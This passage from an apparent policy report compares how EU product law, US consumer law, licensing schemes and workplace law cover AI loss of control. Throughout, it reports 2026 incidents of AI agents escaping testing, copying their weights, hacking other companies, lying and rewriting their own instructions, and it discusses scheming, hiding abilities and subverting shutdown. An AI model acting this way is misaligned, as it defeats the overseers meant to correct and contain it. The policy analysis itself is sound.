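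Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. In their account, these groups appeal to an arms race with China and to speculative dangers to human existence, which makes rapid adoption seem more urgent than meeting established standards. The groups also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", in much weaker senses. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that armed forces may therefore adopt unreliable systems that an adversary could exploit, which would damage the national security used to justify rapid adoption.

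This is almost the opposite of the complaint that security agencies overlook loss of control. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talking about loss of control is part of the problem, and they would probably distrust Ortega's national security cases because he adapted them from the AI safety cases they criticise. Their description of the danger as speculative has become harder to defend since the summer of 2026, at least for small losses of control. Their point about thresholds has held up better. In October Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks", but he didn't define "adequately", which leaves each company to set its own threshold.

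Their nuclear example also weakens part of their case, because the United States developed strict methods for judging nuclear risks during the Cold War, when it faced a much clearer arms race than it does today. National security concerns can give people an excuse to lower safety standards, but they don't make it necessary.

Secrecy, like that around the American benchmarks and testing framework, makes this harder to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone, without verifiable evidence. When the tests are secret, the public can't tell a strict one from a lenient one. There are good reasons to hide some details, since a published test for biological weapons might help someone build a weapon. These reasons are much weaker for loss of control, where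 a developer could warn others about an escaped model without giving attackers instructions. If OpenAI's account of the July breach had been classified, Anthropic might never have searched its own logs.

Britain has shown that a security body can be more open. The prime minister received the AI Security Institute's letter on 29 November and had it published the next day. Companies also keep secrets. At the same session, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

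## Product safety and consumer protection

Product regulators can act without finding an adversary. If a kettle gives people electric shocks, an authority can take it off sale whether the cause is a cheap part, a design mistake or sabotage. This could make product law a good fit for loss of control, which may involve no attacker. But product rules usually apply once a product goes on sale, and the AI agents that broke into other companies in the summer of 2026 were still in testing.

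Product safety law covers whether a product is safe to sell, and consumer protection law covers whether a business has deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. A chatbot could comply with one and violate the other. If a company warned buyers that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, it would not have deceived them, but the chatbot would still be dangerous. If a harmless chatbot posed as a qualified therapist, its users could complain of deception even though nobody was hurt.

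| | Product safety | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Injury and damage; under the EU's AI Act, also breaches of fundamental rights | Deception, unfair treatment, loss of privacy |
| What triggers action | Putting a product on sale, and later a defect or accident | A misleading claim or an unfair practice |
| Who has duties | Makers, importers and sellers | Businesses that deal with consumers |
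| Main tools | Checks before sale, inspections, withdrawals, recalls | Demands for documents, lawsuits, settlements, court orders |

The European Union regulates AI mainly as a product. The United States has no comparable federal law, so federal and state officials have turned to consumer protection laws that are much older than chatbots.

### How the AI Act classifies a system

The AI Act of 2024 uses methods that the EU developed for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It classifies an AI system mostly by its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it under its own name. There are four classes:

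- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation.
- High-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure.
- Systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.
- Everything else, which has almost no new duties.

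The same software can belong to different classes depending on its intended use. A program that summarises documents is lightly regulated when a company sells it to students, but high-risk when the company sells it for ranking job applicants.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own systems, sign a declaration and add the CE mark found on other European products. An independent body takes part in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices that already need outside assessment. Either way, the provider does not need a public authority's approval before selling the system, which a licensing scheme would require.

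Once the system is on sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance. They can demand documents, test the system and order the provider to correct it. They can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which takes the system back from those who already have it or disables it. These tools work well on a service that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can switch it off, but they would be much less useful against an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's server.

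### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
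- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than California's list, since a hiring system that illegally discriminated could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. But it doesn't include near misses. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and did no damage there, none of the four outcomes would have occurred.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must do so as soon as they have established a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement that harms people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. According to the law firm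 Latham & Watkins, failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can also restrict or withdraw the system.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as Cooley explains. The table gives the new timetable, based on a summary by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and on 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

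| Rules | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for machine-readable marks on existing systems | Yes |
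| New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The delay also affects incident reporting. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The 15-day, ten-day and two-day reporting deadlines therefore seem to apply to no systems until December 2027. A company whose hiring system discriminated against thousands of people in December 2026 could face action under data protection or equality law, but it would probably not have to file an AI incident report.

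National authorities may not be ready. Each country was supposed to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but only eight had reported one to the Commission by March 2026, according to high. For now, the Act's rules on general-purpose models matter most for loss of control, and the Commission enforces those itself.

### Models with no single intended use

Classifying by intended purpose works for a system that reads X-rays, but not for a frontier model, which can draft a contract, plan an experiment or search a network for weak points. Its developer can't list every use in the instructions. Other companies build the model into their own products, only some of which, unlike games, will be high-risk. If the ordinary rules applied, a developer could also avoid the strictest duties for a very powerful model by leaving dangerous uses out of the instructions.

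The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations and attached the duties to the model itself. Every provider of such a model has to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are partially exempt.

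Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This separate reporting duty already applies.

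These rules replaced intended purpose with capability as the reason for regulating a product. But they kept another idea from product law, that a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the market.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

"Adequate" and "undue" are open to interpretation, so independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

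The code's safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory must therefore assess loss of control even if it considers the danger speculative. An American developer could leave it out for that reason under the voluntary federal framework.

Measurements relevant to loss of control cover a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as evading human oversight, copying itself or improving other AI systems. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its surroundings allow, such as access to tools and computers. Measuring propensities fills the gap in the American tests, which measure only hacking ability.

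The developer then compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, allows a margin for error, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to explain the decision in a report to the AI Office around the time of release. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. But the code sets no numerical limits for these measurements, so each developer largely chooses its own threshold, which is the practice Khlaaf and Myers West object to. The AI Office can challenge a weak threshold, though it would have to argue against a company that knows far more about the model.

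The code has the same two-day, ten-day and 15-day reporting limits as Article 73, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly include theft of a model's weights and a model copying out its own weights. These limits run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

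This is the most direct loss-of-control trigger in the laws described so far, because a model that copied its own weights out of a laboratory could qualify even if nobody was injured. But a model that misled its testers and stayed inside the laboratory's network would not obviously count as a breach, and developers can disagree with regulators about what is "serious".

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

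### What the AI Office has enforced

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and order corrective measures, such as taking a model off the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement unit had 36 people when these powers began, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 more. Even with the added staff, the office has few people to supervise dozens of companies, several of which have more staff working on a single model.

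The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. In its questions, the office now assumes that companies have already prepared their documents. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about testing, risk reduction and security. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

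The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered about the summer's break-ins to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a panel of scientific advisers in October that the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

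These are the right questions to ask about loss of control, but so far enforcement consists only of asking them, and the reports describe no finding that either company broke the law. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post". According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI also told the AI Office about the breach, so his complaint may be mainly about timing.

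### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can apply these tests to a chatbot without an AI-specific law.

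In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists the seven companies: Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The FTC asked how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it also asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they approve new characters and whether they follow children's privacy rules.

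The FTC acted under its power to study industries, which lets it compel companies to provide information without accusing them of anything. It would have to open a case against a particular company to win an order or a settlement. The inquiry could still change companies' behaviour, because a company that has never tested its chatbot on the problems teenagers bring to it would have to admit this in writing.

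A second investigation is more closely related to loss of control. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. The request for marketing materials fits the agency's powers because a company that advertised strong safeguards while knowing that they had failed could have deceived its customers. An agent's escape is not in itself a deceptive practice.

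Curi also writes that a White House task force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, had announced the week before that all AI companies must report incidents and fix them immediately. If the government can enforce this, it may do more for incident reporting than any consumer case. But an announcement isn't a statute, and a company could challenge a penalty in court.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC, using their own consumer laws. By June 2026, several had begun a joint investigation of OpenAI over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Florida sued the company that month. On 14 October, West Virginia, Arkansas, Nebraska, Kansas, Iowa, Montana, Idaho and Arizona sued in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms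 Teens*, 2026).

The states claim that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also claim it draws personal information out of teenagers, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also cover AI agents that hacked other companies, lied to people and rewrote their own instructions. Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in its complaint. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, after many or perhaps all of the incidents in the complaints.

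Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit in which a family blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide, and they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company then went bankrupt, and in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and other users in any sale. They pointed out that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could remove the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

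In November Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of users' chats and personal data (Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026)). A week later, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The auction was scheduled for 1 December (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)).

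The monitor is a real remedy, but it protects data and does not make a chatbot safer. Consumer law can achieve much more when states work together. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. That case was about social media and drew on years of evidence about teenagers' use of it, so it is an uncertain guide to what states could win in cases about chatbots, and an even less certain one for escaped agents.

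In 2021 the FTC also ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A similar order would seriously threaten a frontier developer. But the FTC was punishing Everalbum for misusing people's photos, and a developer that obtained its data lawfully and then lost control of its model would not have committed the same offence.

### A model that nobody buys

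If a developer never sells a model and only uses it internally to write code and run experiments, there is no buyer who could be harmed by a defect or misled by a false advertisement. The model still has access to the company's computers, may be more capable than anything on sale, and could escape. Several of the incidents in 2026 involved models in roughly this position.

The AI Act covers some in-house use. A company in Paris that builds a hiring system for its own personnel department puts the system into service, so it will have the duties of a provider once the high-risk rules apply. Duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate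 article exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The Act's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself, supports arguments both for and against applying the duties to models used only inside a company. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A company could argue that its internal model is still in development. The Commission could answer that a model used for months to write a commercial product's code is no longer a prototype and is essential to that product.

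Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened in the Hugging Face case, where some of the affected customers were in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch take a position between these two, concluding that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

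Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The Commission's reading has a stronger practical case, since a company could otherwise avoid responsibility for damage in Europe by calling the model that caused it a test version. But even under the Commission's reading, the duties to test for loss of control and secure the model, which are useful before an escape, might not bind the developer until after one. An internal model that sabotaged its developer's safety research, or escaped and did damage only in the United States, could remain outside the Act altogether. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among the Commission's new powers, but that is the power a court would be most likely to question.

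The code partly makes up for this when a developer plans to release the model. The developer has to assess the risks in time for the release, so it needs to test for loss of control during development. This gives the AI Office a record of earlier problems, though possibly months after they happened. If a developer never releases its best model, the AI Office gets no such record. California does require large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from internal use.

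Consumer protection law applies to an internal model less directly, through what the company tells customers about its other products. The eight states use this argument when they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. They could also argue that the escape was unfair to consumers if it injured users of a service the agent attacked. Neither argument would give a regulator the right to test the model or set a standard for containing it. The deception argument also works best against companies that have made detailed public promises, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise making fewer of them.

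## Licensing and registration before release

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A developer can limit its responsibility under consumer law by promising less, but under licensing it would have to satisfy the authority whatever it had promised. Politicians and journalists sometimes also use "licensing" for weaker requirements that apply before release.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | What happens if the evidence of safety is poor |
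|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Applies, and proves that it meets a standard | The authority can refuse, and can later suspend or withdraw a licence |
| Registration | Gives the authority its details, and sometimes documents | The authority records them anyway |
| Self-certification | Checks its own product and declares that it complies, as with most high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | The developer should not sell, but an authority may find out only afterwards |
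| Voluntary testing | Lets a government institute test the model | The developer decides what to do |

In older licensing systems, applicants know fairly precisely what they have to prove. To run a nuclear power plant in the United States, a company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant would adequately protect the public even in certain accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. For water-cooled reactors, the rules have long set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel in such an accident, and engineers at both the company and the commission can calculate whether a design meets it. To sell a new medicine, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine works and is safe enough for its purpose, normally with controlled trials in patients.

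Nuclear and drug regulation both start well before a product reaches customers. A company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it, and the drug regulator can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes a dose. An AI licence that applied only at release would take effect much later in development.

### China's clearance of public services

Since 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Companies must file details of the algorithm within ten working days of launching the service, so registration can happen after release.

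China's 2023 interim measures set a stricter procedure for generative AI services offered to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Because a provider can fail the assessment, the requirement is close to a licence.

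To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into testable criteria covering 31 categories of risk.

The regulator is well placed to judge most of this evidence because its staff can question a chatbot and have years of experience deciding which answers the Communist Party would object to. But a model could give acceptable answers about Chinese history and still copy itself to another server if it had the tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target content and security harms, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well.

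China's national cyber security standards committee already lists loss of human control as a risk in its non-binding safety framework, and in 2025 it added preventing loss of control as a principle. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have published voluntary thresholds for loss of control and other dangers. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, but it hasn't published the results.

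The Cyberspace Administration could add such tests to an assessment companies already have to pass, which would be easier than creating a new system. The tests would still not cover models a company uses only internally, because the measures apply to services for the public.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, tests mainly for content, which fits the argument that agencies look for the harms they already know. However, the regulator also issued the measures that list those harms, so the Chinese case can't show whether the agency or the wording of the measures matters more.

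### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original version banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban set a standard for release, but developers would not have needed the state's permission.

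Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act no longer bans risky releases. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing.

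The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), still has one provision that looks like a licence. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the system. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, not what the model can do, so the developer doesn't have to disprove any harm. The act gives the state no power to refuse or suspend a model because it is dangerous.

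A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a developer fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its safety measures or breaks its own published safety framework. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can lower its risk of a penalty for breaking it by committing to less.

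New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. New York copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It also copied California's narrow list of incidents, in which a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, so the state will get earlier reports of the same few kinds of incidents.

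California's law also doesn't require developers to give the state a named person to call. The three contacts partly fill this gap. They must be able to answer official inquiries, but they don't have to be able to shut a model down.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. The department licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses, and its staff have long experience of reviewing applications and refusing them. But legislators didn't give it the power to issue AI licences, so in this case the statute's wording has mattered more than the choice of agency.

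The agency's experience could matter more if legislators strengthen the act. The office can already add reporting requirements through its own rules. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would also require the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide which precautions were good enough, much as financial regulators do with a bank's risk controls.

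New York's AI oversight office would need more technical staff to do this well. In September, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. His background suits checking whether companies have filed the right documents, but judging whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring takes different skills. The state could also investigate requiring an AI "kill switch", Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

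### Tests that nobody has to pass

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Department of Energy 90 days from the bill becoming law to set up a programme for testing AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to register.

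The programme would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use by an adversary as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. They also include scheming, which the bill defines as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown. An attempt would count even if nobody was hurt.

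The bill covers loss of control much more fully than the laws in California and New York do, but its definition is so broad that almost every model would be nearly certain to have an incident. Testers would need a narrower measure to distinguish a chatbot that makes mistakes from an agent that disables its own monitoring.

A developer would also not have to disprove any of these harms. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a release. A developer that had cooperated could release a model even if it did badly in every test.

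Officials might still be able to delay a release by asking for more material, because a developer that hadn't supplied it would not be in compliance. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" for a similar reason, and expects it to become active regulation. The bill supports that expectation by requiring the department to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

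The department could probably judge some of the evidence well. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they have powerful computers and staff cleared to handle secrets. Their experience with weapons would help most with weapons risks and less with loss of control. The bill also provides no new money.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no later action in June 2026. In September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but they have sponsored more than one, so it may not be this one. Unless the 2025 bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

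### Proposals with a power to refuse

Two other proposals in Congress go further. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should test the models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is weaker than a licence if developers may release a model whenever the government does nothing. By the end of the month, bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

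The Ban Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would create a true licensing system for "advanced" AI. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counted as advanced, issue permits for work on it, and have complete access to companies' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

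Democrats made gains in the November elections, but any such bill would still need to survive a presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) sees the new Congress as a chance for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A proposal that stops short of licensing may have better prospects. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

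### Who bears the cost of doubt

The main argument for licensing is that it can prevent harm. A fine after a serious loss of control might come too late to do any good, and the state would first have to discover what had happened. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the test records and the engineers who understand them.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that testers can't tell whether a model is hiding some of its abilities. Under New York's law, the developer may release the model unless the developer's own framework forbids it. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for better evidence. Sanders and his allies want this kind of protection, and some in the industry have too. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired.

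Opponents reply that nobody knows what evidence would be good enough. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. He considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, but people who worry much more about catastrophe can't answer those questions either. Officials also lack an agreed definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues warn could lead to false alarms. Reactor designers can calculate a temperature limit, but there is no comparable limit for a model's tendency to resist shutdown. Without one, a regulator would have to refuse almost everything or approve models on weak evidence, which could give the public false confidence.

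Because a model's abilities and tendencies are hard to measure, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where people use it, which tools it has and what it has permission to do. A regulator could check these conditions without determining what the model would do if it had the chance. For example, it could license an agent to schedule repairs at a power station on the condition that the agent has no access to the controls. Nuclear regulators similarly require containment buildings in case other precautions fail. Licensing on such conditions would suit a known use better than a general-purpose model that thousands of companies will connect to their own tools.

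### Delay, incumbents and capture

Licensing also delays release. If frontier models' cyber security abilities keep doubling about every five months, a six-month review would keep a model off the market for longer than one doubling. Companies and governments that wanted to use it to find and fix security flaws would have to wait too. The Trump administration warns that heavy regulation would help China. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, but that objection applies only to separate state licences, not to a single federal one.

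Some opponents distrust licensing because large companies have asked for it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this kind of regulatory capture. Meta was giving away its models at the time and had its own commercial reasons to oppose licensing. The concern is still reasonable, because a new company has to pay for an application before it sells anything, while an established one can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales.

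A high threshold would exempt most start-ups. According to Stan, Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough for the Senate draft to cover. But a rival would need a licence just as it was about to compete with them, so a threshold would only delay the problem.

Capture can also happen after a licensing system begins. A regulator with only a few licence holders would depend on them for information, and its staff perhaps for future jobs. New York's developers will pay for the office that oversees them, though this arrangement is common in financial regulation and protects the office from budget cuts. Outside testers and published reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for independent assessments where feasible, but the assessments would be classified.

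### Licensing work inside a laboratory

A licence for release would not have prevented the July breach. Keshav Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. He adds that laboratories' internal models sometimes have fewer safeguards than their public systems.

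The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers part of this gap. Its ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, but a company that starts training an advanced system for commercial use would already have to take part in the programme. The department could therefore test a model before release, though it couldn't order the developer to stop using it. Requiring a permit for the work itself, as in the Ban Superintelligence Act, would give officials that power.

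Such a permit would need a clear scope. Laboratories already use AI to help build their next models, and Lorica asks whether a ban on AI improving itself would cover a coding agent that improves training software, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. If every such task needed a permit, officials would supervise much of a laboratory's daily work. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation of each internal model before a developer uses it to build the next one. This would be more like permission to run a drug trial than permission to sell a drug, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as passing.

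## Workplace safety and protection for staff who report dangers

Workplace safety law applies inside an AI laboratory whether or not the developer releases a model, so it avoids the main weakness of product rules and release licences. However, it mainly covers injury or danger to workers. It plainly applies when a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist, but it may not apply when an AI agent escapes over the internet, since that may not endanger anyone in the laboratory.

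Employers have most of the duties. American employers have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure their staff, while British and Australian employers must do whatever is reasonably practicable to keep people safe. A general duty suits new technology because inspectors can enforce it before anyone has written a specific rule.

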